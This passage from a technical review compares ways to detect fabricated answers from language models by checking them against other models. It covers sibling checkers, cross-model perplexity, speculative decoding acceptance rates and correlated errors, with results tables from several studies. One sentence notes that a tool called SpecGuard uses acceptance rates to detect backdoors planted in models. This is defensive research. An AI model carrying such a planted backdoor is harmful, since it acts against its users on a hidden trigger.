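Using the checker adds approximately *pN*ᵥ/*N*ₜ times the computation needed to resample the target alone, where *p* is the fraction of questions the checker answers, and *N*ᵥ and *N*ₜ are the numbers of parameters in the checker and the target. The formula follows from a rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. Since both models answer each question ten times, the number of answers cancels out. The formula omits the entailment model, whose computation Xue and colleagues estimated at less than 9% of the checker's. A 70-billion-parameter checker with a 7-billion-parameter target adds ten times the computation of resampling if it answers every question, and five times if it answers half. If the sizes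 are reversed, checking every question adds a tenth of the computation of resampling.

Xue and colleagues tested five models in every combination of target and checker, for a total of 20 pairs. The table gives averages over the four targets that Llama 3 70B checked. The last two columns show how many questions had to go to the checker to get 70% or 95% of the largest gain.

| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | Questions checked for 70% of the gain | Questions checked for 95% of the gain |
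|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Xue and colleagues describe this as high performance with very little computation, which seems generous because the rule skips the checker on only 13.5–28% of questions. The rule is more attractive if a smaller improvement is acceptable, because it achieves 70% of the gain by using the checker on fewer than half of the questions.

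Weaker checkers need more careful use. With a checker stronger than the target, detection generally kept improving as *p* increased, but when Llama 2 13B checked Llama 3 70B, detection improved at first and then declined. This is partly because, once a question reaches the second stage, the verdict depends only on the distance between the models and not on the target's own consistency. If every question goes to a weak checker, its mistakes will therefore cause false alarms even on answers that the target gave consistently and correctly.

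Only two of the 20 pairs are true siblings: Llama 2 13B checked by Llama 2 70B, and the reverse. Xue and colleagues plot the results for these pairs but don't report separate figures. Because the 70B model is stronger, the general pattern suggests that detection for the 13B model would improve steadily with more checks, using up to 5.4 times the compute needed to resample it. Checking the 70B model with the 13B model would add at most 0.19 times the compute needed to resample the 70B model, but too many checks could make detection worse. The gains of 0.07 to 0.10 in the table come from other pairs. Two of the four targets there are Llama 2 models, which share a developer with Llama 3 70B but belong to an earlier generation.

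### Several checkers of similar size

Hamidieh and colleagues used models of similar size from different developers: Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model was the target in turn, with the others as checkers. They avoided near-copies because a checker that behaves like the target will agree with its errors. When they tested copies of the target with random noise added to the parameters, the improvement was smaller overall. Siblings are less alike than such copies but probably more alike than models from different developers, so the results from different developers' models may overstate how much a sibling would help.

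One method calculates three kinds of uncertainty from two averages. Self-similarity, *S*, is the average similarity among the target's answers. Cross-similarity, *C*, is the average similarity between the target's answers and the checkers' answers.

- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 − *S*.
- Epistemic uncertainty is *S* − *C*.
- Total uncertainty is the sum of the two.

"Aleatoric" has an unusual meaning here. A model that guesses at random because it lacks a fact gets a high aleatoric score, although Ahdritz and colleagues would call that uncertainty epistemic.

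Suppose a target nearly always gives the same answer (*S* = 0.95) and the checkers mostly give others (*C* = 0.40). Its aleatoric uncertainty is 0.05, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.55 and the total is 0.60. Resampling would suggest that the answer is safe, while the total indicates a problem. The table compares this case with a target whose own answers vary widely:

| Target | *S* | *C* | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
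|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, but at odds with the checkers | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Unsure | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The totals match because self-similarity cancels out: (1 − *S*) + (*S* − *C*) = 1 − *C*. Total uncertainty is therefore the average dissimilarity between the target and the checkers. This equals Xue and colleagues' distance between models, averaged over several checkers, and corresponds to setting λ to 1 in their weighted average. The target's self-consistency has no separate influence on the final score, even though the method appears to combine two signals.

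Hamidieh and colleagues tried different weights for the aleatoric and epistemic terms, and giving self-consistency some extra weight helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is equivalent to one-third distance among the target model's own answers and two-thirds distance between models. This raised the average AUROC from 0.817 to 0.825 on TriviaQA and from 0.727 to 0.739 on Natural Questions, but lowered it from 0.733 to 0.701 on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions.

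#### Results with equal numbers of answers

The main experiment covered ten tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, translation and summarization. Both methods used ten answers per question, all from the target for self-consistency and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA (questions within a conversation) and 0.13 on translation from German. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gain was only about 0.02.

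Some of these gains depend on very few errors. Each task had only 100 questions, and each AUROC for CoQA and translation is based on just three to nine wrong answers. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers. Results also vary within the study. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of total uncertainty with ten answers is 0.78 in the main results and 0.87 in a later test of different sample sizes. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

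Total uncertainty also did worse than self-consistency in 8 of the 50 combinations of model and task, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.1 8B was the target in five of the eight. On its answers to arithmetic problems, AUROC was 0.727 with self-consistency and 0.626 with total uncertainty. Llama got 69% of these problems right, compared with 35–61% for the other four models, so the models checking it probably contradicted many correct answers.

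Better ranking had a modest practical benefit. If a system withheld the 20% of HotpotQA answers with the highest warning scores, 69.2% of the rest would be correct when the scores came from total uncertainty, and 66.2% when they came from self-consistency. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%.

Sampling more answers from the target did not make self-consistency perform as well as total uncertainty. In the test of sample sizes on TriviaQA, self-consistency with 20 answers had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.84, depending on the target. Total uncertainty with five answers, one from each model, had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93. This would be expected if the target repeats many of its errors across samples.

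The comparison worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. On tasks where different models succeeded on different questions, the checkers often contradicted the target model when it was correct. Across the tasks, the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty correlated at 0.72 with the overlap in correct answers. On tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summarization, the models also disagreed in ways that had little to do with error.

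#### The size of the checker

Hamidieh and colleagues kept Mistral 7B as the target and paired it with checkers of different sizes, one at a time. Even a checker less than half the target's size improved on self-consistency. On TriviaQA, larger and more capable checkers helped more. This agrees with the evidence that larger models recall more rare facts, but the test does not separate the effect of size from that of overall ability.

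The researchers also reversed the experiment, keeping the checkers at 7 to 9 billion parameters and using targets of several sizes from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Detection tended to get worse as the target grew, with or without checkers, but the checkers still helped even when the target was Qwen2.5 32B. The researchers excluded checkers from the target's own family, so the experiment shows that several small models from other developers can help check a larger one, but it doesn't show whether one small sibling can.

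### When should the checker be asked?

Hamidieh and colleagues disagree with Xue and colleagues about which answers most need checking by another model. The two-stage rule accepts very consistent answers without using the checker, on the assumption that they are probably right. In the Elkie Brooks error, the distance within the target's answers was only 0.183, so the rule would accept the error whenever t₁ was above that value. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that another model is most useful for catching such confident errors.

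They pooled their tasks and sorted the answers into three equal groups by aleatoric uncertainty. In the most consistent group, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The difference remained significant among the most consistent 5% of answers, where resampling gives almost no warning of errors. It was smaller in the other two groups.

Part of this pattern follows from the definition of epistemic uncertainty as *S* − *C*, which cannot exceed the self-similarity *S* unless the cross-similarity *C* is negative. Epistemic uncertainty can reach 0.95 for a target with a self-similarity of 0.95, but only 0.30 for one with a self-similarity of 0.30, however strongly the checkers disagree. This limits how much the scores of wrong and right answers can differ when the target is inconsistent, so the shrinking difference doesn't prove that a checker adds nothing in those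 cases. The result for confident answers is more persuasive, because their score depends almost entirely on whether the checkers agree.

Xue and colleagues' results show that checking answers in the middle range of consistency captures much of the available gain. They did not compare this with running the same number of checks on the most consistent answers, so their results don't show that confident answers can safely skip the check. Obtaining 95% of the gain required checking 72–86.5% of questions, which probably included many with answers outside the uncertain middle.

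Both positions can be reasonable because they serve different aims. Suppose a target gives 600 very consistent answers, 60 of them wrong, and 200 moderately consistent ones, 100 of them wrong. Assume that the checker contradicts 70% of the wrong answers in each group:

| Target's answers | Questions checked | Errors exposed | Errors exposed per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very consistent | 600 | 42 | 7 |
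| Moderately consistent | 200 | 70 | 35 |

If only 200 checks are possible, the moderately consistent answers are the better choice, since each check there exposes five times as many errors as a check on the confident answers. But resampling has already given some warning about the moderately consistent answers, while the 42 confident errors would reach the user with no warning if they weren't checked.

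The better policy therefore depends on how many confident errors the target makes, how much harm each one causes, and how strong the checker is, because a weak checker will contradict some of the 540 consistent answers that are right. Neither study compared the two policies with the same budget, and Hamidieh and colleagues did not test sibling models.

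## How can disagreement be measured without a second answer?

Disagreement can be measured by giving the checker the question and the target's answer, then computing the probability the checker assigns to each token of that answer. This takes less computation than having the checker write its own answer and then judging whether the two answers mean the same thing. However, the checker may still assign a low probability to a correct answer because of its wording.

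### Scoring an answer in one pass

A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in the text it reads, not only at the end. Writing an answer takes one pass per token, because each token depends on the ones before it. An answer that already exists takes a single pass, called a prefill. The check has four steps:

1. Join the question and the target's answer into one text.
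2. Run the checker over the text once, without letting it write anything.
3. For each token of the answer, record the probability that the checker gave it after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer.
4. Combine these records into one score.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, define two such scores:

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ))

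cross-model entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token the target wrote at position t, and pₜ(v) is the checker's probability for token v at that position. The inner sum in the second formula covers the checker's whole vocabulary.

Suppose a target invents the year a museum opened and writes "opened in 1923", which is three tokens long:

| Token | Target's probability | Checker's probability |
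|---|---|---|
| opened | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| in | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1923 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The target's perplexity on its own answer is about 1.16, which suggests near certainty. The cross-model perplexity is about 4.8, almost entirely because of the year.

When the checker gives a probability of 0.02 to the year that the target wrote, it may have put nearly all the rest on one other year, or it may have spread its probability evenly over 50 years. Cross-model perplexity is the same in both cases, but cross-model entropy is higher in the second. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) uses the gap between the log-probabilities of the checker's most likely token and the token that the target wrote. This gap also separates the two cases.

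| Checker's probabilities for the year | Surprise at "1923" (−ln p) | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 1931, 0.03 for 1930, 0.02 for 1923 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.02 for each of 50 years | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |

Only the first checker contradicts the target. Cross-model entropy therefore measures the checker's doubt more than disagreement, and it is low even when the checker knows the right answer and the target doesn't. It can still help detect fabrication if the facts that a checker doesn't know tend to be unknown to the target too.

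### Speculative and contrastive decoding

Many systems already run two siblings over the same text to save time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and a large model computes its own probabilities for all of them in one pass. The software accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p_large/p_small). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement token from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) credits the method to Leviathan et al. (2023) and Chen et al. (2023).

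If the small model had drafted "opened in 1923" and the large one had checked it, the acceptance probabilities would be 1 for "opened", 0.63 for "in" and 0.02 for "1923". On average, the chance of accepting a token is Σ min(p_large, p_small), summed over the vocabulary. *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) notes that this equals 1 minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. For example, if the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the small one gives them 0.5 each, the chance of acceptance is 0.8.

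Gorbett and Jana describe cross-model perplexity as this acceptance signal added up over a whole answer. The two differ slightly because their formula leaves out the target's own probability. If both siblings give an unusual but correct word a probability of 0.02, speculative decoding always accepts it, while cross-model perplexity rises. Dividing cross-model perplexity by the target's own perplexity would restore the missing term. In the museum example this gives 4.8 ÷ 1.16, or about 4.2. But this requires the target's probabilities, which many developers hide.

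Contrastive decoding, a method from 2022, uses the same ratio to choose tokens. It first excludes tokens that are very unlikely under the large model. For each remaining token, it subtracts the small sibling's log-probability from the large one's, and it favours the token with the biggest difference. The reasoning is that faults such as repetition are worse in the small model, so subtraction reduces them. For the invented year, the difference is ln 0.02 − ln 0.9, or −3.8.

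A system that uses speculative decoding could, with almost no extra computation, record how often the large model accepts the draft. *SpecGuard* (2026) records this for each query, but uses it to find backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model). The closest work on fabrication is *SFAD* (2026), which treats conflict between the draft and the large model as a sign that the output departs from a supplied document. Its draft model needs special training on examples of such errors. There seems to be no published test of how well fabrications can be separated from correct answers using ordinary siblings' acceptance rates or the differences that contrastive decoding uses.

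The signal may be weak. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, used TinyLlama 1.1B to draft for Llama 2 7B, a pair from different developers. Acceptance depended more on task type than on a token's position in the draft, and its correlation with entropy was only −0.15 to −0.20. Casual chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate. A low rate may therefore reflect the kind of question more than the truth of the answer. Accepted tokens can also be wrong. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that errors often arise where both models are uncertain but still agree on a plausible token.

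### Why a shared vocabulary helps

Acceptance rates and log-probability differences compare two probabilities for the same token, so both models must split text into tokens the same way, as siblings usually do. Cross-model perplexity doesn't require this, because the checker can split the answer again using its own vocabulary, but the split affects the score. If a wrong name is one token with a probability of 0.02, its perplexity is 50. If the checker's vocabulary splits the name in two and the second half is certain once the first is known, the perplexity is about 7.

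Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Local*, had to work around this problem when comparing the perplexities of small models that each specialized in one language. They expected a Spanish model to have higher perplexity than the others on a false statement about a Spanish king. They grouped tokens into words and kept the highest perplexity within each word. Because some models have higher perplexities on any text, they then rescaled each model's scores using its perplexity on the question.

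The results were weak. The words the method marked overlapped with those marked by human annotators by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Marking every word as false scores about the same, and other systems reach about 0.6. The method's scores did correlate with the annotations, at 0.11 to 0.42 depending on the language. Most of the specialized models came from one family, but they differed in training language, not size.

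### Results for whole answers

Gorbett and Jana tested the idea on complete answers, using seven models from five families: Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B), Llama 3 (1B and 8B), Gemma 3 270M, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Each target gave one answer per question, always choosing its most likely token, to up to 2,000 questions in each of four settings:

- MMLU, where the answer is a single letter
- TriviaQA with a passage that contains the answer
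- TriviaQA without the passage, so that the target must recall the fact
- GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems with written working

They compared the two scores with the target's own entropy, semantic entropy from ten resampled answers, and answer agreement, which is whether the target's answer exactly matches the checker's. The table gives mean AUROCs for pairs in which the checker's accuracy exceeded the target's by more than five percentage points.

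| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Answer agreement | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

In the paper's main result, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.727 over all 15 pairs tested on MMLU, compared with 0.595 for the target's own entropy. According to the abstract, both new scores beat the target's own uncertainty across the benchmarks, but on TriviaQA without the passage, the setting closest to fabrication, the target's own entropy did slightly better on average. Cross-model perplexity beat it there for only 7 of 15 pairs. In four of those seven, the target was the tiny Gemma model, which got 10% of the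 questions right.

Answer agreement did better than either new score in all four settings, even though its only values are "same" and "different". The advantage of the new scores is that the checker doesn't have to write anything, but this matters little on MMLU, where an answer is one letter.

#### The two sibling pairs

Most of these averages come from models of different families. The only sibling pairs are Qwen 0.5B checked by Qwen 7B and Llama 1B checked by Llama 8B, and the two Llama models come from different releases (3.2 and 3). The "other family" column in the table shows the cross-model perplexity result when the larger model of the other family checks the same target.

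| Target and test | Target's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity, sibling | Cross-model perplexity, other family | Cross-model entropy, sibling | Answer agreement, sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, MMLU | 0.588 | 0.841 | 0.749 | 0.583 | 0.843 |
| Qwen 0.5B, TriviaQA with passage | 0.778 | 0.816 | 0.616 | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| Qwen 0.5B, TriviaQA without passage | 0.782 | 0.793 | 0.776 | 0.817 | 0.833 |
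| Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.640 | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.970 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 0.654 | 0.817 | 0.786 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| Llama 1B, TriviaQA without passage | 0.840 | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.814 | 0.845 |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 0.559 | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.614 | 0.875 |

When the checker was a sibling model, cross-model perplexity beat the target's own entropy in all seven tests, though in one by only 0.011. The highest value for cross-model perplexity in the study was 0.938, for the Llama pair.

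Gorbett and Jana conclude that on multiple choice the score depends on diversity between model families, because the AUROC on MMLU did not rise with the capability gap and the best result came from two models of similar size and different families (OLMo checked by Qwen 7B, at 0.896). The sibling pairs suggest a different reading, since the sibling did better than the other family's checker in every row, including three in which the sibling was less accurate. When the checkers' answers were compared instead, the more accurate checker did better in five of the six cases with published figures, whichever family it came from.

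This may be because siblings phrase and format answers alike, so less of the larger one's surprise comes from wording and more from content. That would be an advantage of using siblings for this kind of check. But the paper tests only two targets and gives no error margins for single pairs, and one of the seven differences is only 0.001.

### What the score responds to in each setting

On multiple choice, cross-model perplexity mostly measures whether the checker would have picked the same letter. The answer is one token, so the perplexity is 1 divided by the checker's probability for that letter. If it is below 2, the letter has more than half the probability and must be the checker's choice. Above 4, another letter must be more likely, provided the checker gives all its probability to the four letters. Between 2 and 4, either is possible. As expected from this overlap, the averages for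 cross-model perplexity and answer agreement on MMLU differ by less than 0.01. Perplexity also reflects how confident the checker is, which may be why it did better for the Llama siblings.

In long answers, one false token has little effect on the average. Suppose a checker gives each of 200 tokens of working a probability of 0.9 and one wrong number a probability of 0.02. The perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if the number had been as probable as the rest. Scoring only the final number avoids this dilution, but the checker has already read the target's working, and a wrong result that follows from wrong working is easy to predict. On the eight GSM8K pairs for which Gorbett and Jana tried both, the mean AUROC was 0.663 for the full text and 0.618 for the final number. For the Qwen siblings, scoring the final number alone gave 0.456, slightly worse than chance. Answer agreement gave 0.970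 for the same pair, because Qwen 7B solved each problem independently and got 90% of them right.

Some of the TriviaQA results may reflect format more than knowledge. Llama 8B answered 67% of the questions correctly without the passage but only 43% with it, although the passage should help. The limit of eight tokens per answer may have cut off some correct answers. The 1B model scored 55% with the passage, and the study included no pairs whose checker was less accurate than the target, which would explain why it has no result for the Llama pair in that setting. When Qwen 7B checked OLMo's answers with the passage, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.466, while answer agreement between the same two models reached 0.849. Agreement couldn't have scored that high if the models had mostly made the same mistakes, so the low perplexity score can't be mainly due to shared gaps in knowledge,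 which is how Gorbett and Jana explain weak results in this setting.

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) finds that a model's log-probability for an answer usually correlates with correctness within one set of questions, but that the strength and even the direction of the correlation depend on the set. A perplexity threshold that works for trivia therefore may not work for other kinds of questions.

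#### A correction to the routing figures

Gorbett and Jana also used the scores to decide which questions to send from the weaker model to the stronger one. They report how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this routing recovers, averaged over every possible share of questions sent. They state that random routing would score 0, but by their formula it scores 0.5, because sending a random share *c* of the questions recovers a share *c* of the gap, and *c* averages 0.5 between 0 and 1.

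The correction makes the mathematics results look much weaker. On GSM8K, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.628 and the target's own entropy averaged 0.583, both only modestly better than chance. For the Qwen siblings, cross-model perplexity scored 0.537. The MMLU results hold up better, with an average of 0.803 and sibling results of 0.793 and 0.869.

### Checkers weaker than the target

The largest model in a family has only weaker siblings to check it, and Gorbett and Jana did not test weaker models checking stronger ones. Grotov and Malykh ran a closer test, in which Qwen3 4B read the work of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger programming model from the same developer. They tried to predict whether the larger model's code would run without errors. They calculated the small model's surprise, gap and entropy at each token over the last three steps of work, summarized these values in 50 numbers,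 and trained a simple classifier on past successes and failures.

An unmodified small model gave an AUROC of 0.61 on a set of real software problems, barely better than the 0.57 from asking the large model how confident it was. Training the small model to imitate the large one raised the AUROC to 0.77. A similar classifier that used the large model's probabilities reached 0.82.

The more closely the small model imitates the large one, the more the cross-model perplexity resembles the large model's own uncertainty. This helps when a developer hides that uncertainty, but it limits imitation's use against fabrication. With a perfect imitation, or a perfectly distilled sibling, the cross-model perplexity would equal the large model's own perplexity.

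In an older method, a weak checker helps without judging the answer. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions and used Llama 2's confidence in its own answers to the same questions. They ranked the questions by confidence and averaged accuracy over every share the system might answer, starting with the most confident. This average was 80.5% with GPT-4's stated confidence and 82.1% with Llama 2 70B's. Llama 2 13B answered only 47% of questions correctly, compared with GPT-4's 73.5%, but its confidence still worked about as well as GPT-4's stated confidence or better. The method works because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, but it would give the same warning whether GPT-4's answer was right or wrong.

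### Asking the checker outright

A system can show the checker the answer and ask whether it is correct, instead of inferring disagreement from probabilities. The checker still needs only one pass, because the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. In Gorbett and Jana's main comparison, this method did little better than chance on MMLU (0.518) and on TriviaQA (0.510 with the passage and 0.526 without). On GSM8K it averaged 0.603. They conclude that a model's explicit judgement is far less informative than its perplexity.

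Other evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that conclusion. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models whether their own multiple-choice answers were true. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this explicit question gave an AUROC of 0.886. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens gave 0.555, and the sum gave 0.753. Qwen2.5 7B is also one of Gorbett and Jana's checkers, and in their tests its explicit judgements on MMLU never scored above 0.572. The two studies used different questions and took the answers from different sources, but a lack of ability in the model seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

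How the probability is read may explain part of it. Phalod added up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", with and without capitals or a leading space, and compared the two totals. Gorbett and Jana used only the probability of "Yes". *Scoring the Wrong Question* examines a similar problem in a widely used software library.

The library looks up the probability of "True" at a point where models usually write a different token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reports tests in which "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability at that point, and the resulting scores were no better than chance on MMLU and worse than chance on TriviaQA. There is no evidence that Gorbett and Jana's code had this fault. But their paper gives two results for the same Qwen siblings on GSM8K, 0.628 in one table and 0.495 in another, so the outcome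 evidently depends on details of the set-up.

Explicit questions aren't reliably better either. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Phalod found that Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.667 when asked outright and 0.742 with summed log-probabilities. TinyLlama scored 0.363 when asked outright, so it was more likely to endorse its wrong answers than its right ones.

Phalod's models judged only their own answers. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) compared both approaches, explicit verdict and likelihood, using a separate checker, usually from another family. The models being checked wrote tool calls, which are structured instructions to do things like issue a refund or query a database. The explicit verdict was better at catching calls that were wrong as a whole, with an AUROC of 0.733 against 0.633 for likelihood on one set. Likelihood was better on some sets where the error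 was in a single value, such as a wrong number in an otherwise valid request (0.643 against 0.594).

The size of the checker mattered for verdicts but not for likelihood scores. Likelihood scores from Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B were within 0.015 of each other, but the larger model gave significantly better verdicts in six of nine comparisons. This suggests that it is better to ask a family's larger members for verdicts, though a smaller one may be enough for likelihood scores. The study did not test any checker below 14 billion parameters.

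Zhao and colleagues also found that a higher likelihood made a call more likely to be wrong when the correct call needed an unusual value and the target had filled in a common one. One remedy is to take the value's log-probability with the user's request and subtract its log-probability without the request. A value that is likely regardless of the request then gets little credit. The same adjustment might help with fabricated facts, since a model that lacks a date may well choose a common one. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only errors that a checker could find by reading the request and the call, and they make no claim about answers that depend on other facts.

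## Do models from one family make the same mistakes?

Sibling models tend to repeat each other's wrong answers more often than unrelated models do. The difference is smaller than one might expect, mainly because models from different developers also share many errors. Comparing models misses the errors they share. Resampling also misses the most troublesome of these, because the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

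### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series. They took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They classed a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any differed. The table gives their counts for TriviaQA and the shares calculated from them.

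| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
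| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay level or increase as models get larger, while inconsistent errors fall. The pattern is less regular on TriviaQA, where self-consistent errors rise steeply among the smallest models, peak at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and are 21–26% below the peak in the largest. But inconsistent errors fall much faster, so about three in ten of the largest models' errors are self-consistent, and resampling can't detect them.

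These shares depend heavily on how a repeated error is defined. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) took only three samples and counted an error as repeated if at least two matched. By that test, 77% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors on TriviaQA were repeated, compared with 19% under the stricter rule. The figure was 42% when matching answers had to imply each other.

To see which methods detect self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues built test sets whose wrong answers were either all self-consistent or all inconsistent. They used four target models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions). Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is close to guessing or worse. This was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected wrong answers that didn't vary, while some of the right answers did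 vary and so got higher warning scores.

Other methods that use only the target also did worse on self-consistent errors. The average probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.46–0.63, and asking the target whether its answer was true scored 0.53–0.75. The best method was a probe, here a small neural network trained on the target's activations and on answers already marked right or wrong. It scored 0.75–0.86 when training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.69–0.79 when they came from different sets.

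### How often does a sibling repeat the error?

Tan and colleagues took the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B and counted how many of them other models also made self-consistently.

| Checker | Same errors, TriviaQA | Same errors, SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B (sibling) | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (sibling) | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (sibling) | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 16% |

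The researchers say that such errors rarely overlap. That seems fair for TriviaQA but less so for SciQ, where the 14-billion-parameter sibling repeats more than a quarter of them. Comparing answers with the 72-billion-parameter sibling could expose at most 86% of these errors on TriviaQA and 78% on SciQ. With Llama 3.1 70B, the limits are 95% and 84%. Real results would be lower, because the table counts an error as shared only if the checker makes it in all 16 of its answers. If the checker gives the same wrong answer half the time, the table leaves that error out, but the checker would still agree with the target half the time.

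Among the small checkers the order is reversed, and the sibling repeats fewer of the target's errors than the Llama model does. On TriviaQA this is mostly because Llama 3.2 3B makes about 25% more self-consistent errors in total. A checker can share few errors with its target simply because it rarely gives the same wrong answer 16 times.

A small model's inconsistency can help expose a larger sibling's errors. If the small model's wrong answers vary between samples, several samples will usually include one that conflicts with the large model's fixed error. This should be common when a small model checks a large one, since only 7% of Qwen2.5 3B's errors on TriviaQA are self-consistent, compared with 29% for the 72B version.

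Darshan and colleagues found that one model often repeats an error on questions where another model's wrong answers vary. They compared LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, two diffusion models from different families, which fill in a masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Both models were wrong on 347 of the same questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of these, and Dream's wrong answers varied on 181 of the 248 (73%). Dream repeated its error while LLaDA's answers varied on only 17 questions. Asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times. Dream gave three different answers, one of which was also *Bleak House*, so a single answer from Dream could have matched LLaDA's and hidden the error. Dream's answers varied on most of the questions it got wrong, so the difference may be larger here than between two siblings whose answers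 vary about equally often.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of identical wrong answers. They used published multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often the two picked the same wrong option.

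On HELM, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

A regression then estimated how much each shared characteristic adds to this rate. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both missed. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, which brings the estimate to 54% for a pair that shares both. Each standard deviation of difference in size lowered the rate by only about 2 points, so choosing a much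 smaller or larger sibling seems to offset little of the family effect.

Accuracy also mattered, but by different amounts on the two leaderboards. On HELM, making both models one standard deviation more accurate raised the rate by about 14 points, while a shared company added 2. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, while sharing a company and an architecture added 14. This difference may arise partly because the Hugging Face sample includes many models that outsiders had adapted from a common base. Such models share parameters, unlike siblings trained separately, so the estimate of 54% may be too high for many siblings.

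In one part of the study, a company's most accurate model served as the judge of other models, and an answer counted as right if it matched the judge's own. This is the same procedure as comparing a target with a checker, and it gives the wrong accuracy by a predictable amount:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the target is right

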